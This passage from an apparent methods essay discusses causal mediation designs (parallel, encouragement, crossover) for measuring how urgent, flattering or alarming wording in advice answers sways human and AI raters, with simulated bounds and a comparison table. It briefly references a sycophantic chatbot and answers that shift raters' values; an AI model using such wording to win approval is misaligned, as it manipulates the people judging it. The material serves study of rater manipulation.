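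That second condition has to hold for every individual, and Imai and colleagues give an example in which it holds only on average. Applied to raters, the example has half of them feel hurried after the urgent version and calm after the plain one, while the other half react the opposite way. Each rater approves of a version only when she is in the state it naturally produces in her. In the first experiment, every rater approves whichever version she reads, so the total effect is zero. In the second, half the raters in every group approve, so the direct effect also appears to be zero, and the formula gives an indirect effect of zero. But any reader of the urgent version would withdraw her approval if she were put into the state the plain version would have produced, so the true indirect effect is 1, the largest possible.

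Such a population is far-fetched, but the design is still useful to someone who doesn't want to rule one out. Imai and colleagues used a simulated population, modelled on the immigration news experiment, to calculate what each design could establish without the second condition. The true indirect effect in that population was 0.301.

| Design | Range of possible indirect effects |
|---|---|
| Randomise only the message | −0.175 to 0.825 |
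| Parallel design | 0.090 to 0.693 |
| Parallel encouragement design | 0.026 to 0.718 |

Only the first range includes zero, so both parallel designs would show that the influence was positive, though not how large it was. But none of the three designs determined the sign of the other version of the indirect effect, $\delta(0)$, whose true value was close to zero.

The encouragement design is for states that an experimenter can't set directly, which include most feelings. The experimenter nudges the state up in some raters and down in others, and doesn't try to change it in the rest. A common method is to have people write about an event in their lives that made them feel a certain way. In the bakery experiment, the nudge would have to come after raters read the answer and before they score it, because the urgent wording might otherwise override it. Raters who get no nudge would need a neutral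 task of the same length, so that forgetting the answer affects all groups equally.

The nudge must affect the score only through the rater's state. Someone who has just written about a financial disaster might read the lease differently because she has been thinking about money, whatever her mood. The nudge also must not move anyone's state in the opposite direction from the one intended, and writing about a fear sometimes relieves it. Even if both conditions hold, the design is most informative about people who respond to the nudge. In the simulation, 73% of those who read the alarming story responded to the nudge, compared with 39% of the others. Raters whose feelings are hard to shift could react differently to urgent answers.

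A crossover design uses each rater twice. She scores a plain version of some lease advice and the experimenter records her state, then she scores an urgent version while the experimenter holds her in that recorded state. The second score would show how she rates the urgent text in the mood the plain one produced, which ordinary experiments can't measure. But she would recognise the advice the second time, and her first score would anchor her second. Imai and colleagues suggest a way to avoid this in a study of hiring. Researchers could send real résumés from Black applicants to some employers, and the same résumés with white-sounding names to others. This works because the qualifications are written on the résumé and stay the same when the name changes. The method can't hold a rater's mood fixed, because her mood isn't part of the text. With an AI judge, which needn't retain the first version,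 an experimenter can record the state and restore it.

### Inseparable wording and changed values

Some wording can't be removed without changing what the answer says. "The lease ties you in for five years with your own savings as the guarantee" may alarm the owner however calmly someone phrases it. If the experimenter softens the sentence until it alarms nobody, raters will be judging a weaker warning. The experimenter can still give raters a true and a false version of the warning and test whether alarm helps them tell the two apart, but that measures how good their judgment is, not how much fear affected the score. Most of these designs therefore work better for urgency and praise that add no information than for frightening facts.

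An answer can also change what a rater values without exciting her. It might include a passing remark that serious owners take risks and cautious ones stay small. An owner who accepts this may approve of advice to sign the lease, calmly and without feeling rushed. Her approval won't fade overnight, she will score the kettle answer as usual, and a warning about emotional wording won't seem to apply. This isn't strictly influence through the rater's state, though Carroll and colleagues' broader notion of a cognitive state would include it.

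A carry-over probe could still detect the change if the standard item depended on the value in question. For example, raters might score advice to a stranger about a risky loan. If they became more tolerant of risk there too, the bakery answer would have changed more than their opinion of one lease. The probe would not show whether it had corrupted their judgment or improved it.

| Design | Urgency | Flattery | Alarm | Run on AI outputs? |
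|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims alone | Exposes a false deadline if the list includes it | Removes compliments easily | May remove a warranted warning | Similar checks with AI judges, which still saw the wording |
| Matched versions in different outside states | Works if pressure has a ceiling | A time limit may stop raters discounting praise | Outside fear may act differently from fear of the lease | Each half separately |
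| Measuring the state | Log the clauses raters open | Ask about mood in a separate pilot | Combine skin conductance with a pilot | Recordings during rating, without varied wording |
| Standard item afterwards | Weak, as hurry may end with the answer | Well suited to a good mood | Contrast may mimic the effect | No |
| Delay | Good if raters remember the answer | Poor, as compliments can last | Fear may fade but leave a belief | Repeated ratings, without matched versions |
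| Warning | May make raters too strict | May leave the pleasant feeling intact | May make raters discount a real danger | Labels on a sycophantic chatbot, with no plain one for comparison |
| Parallel or encouragement | A clock also cuts reading time | Praise from elsewhere may feel different | Writing about fear may relieve it | Not with human raters |
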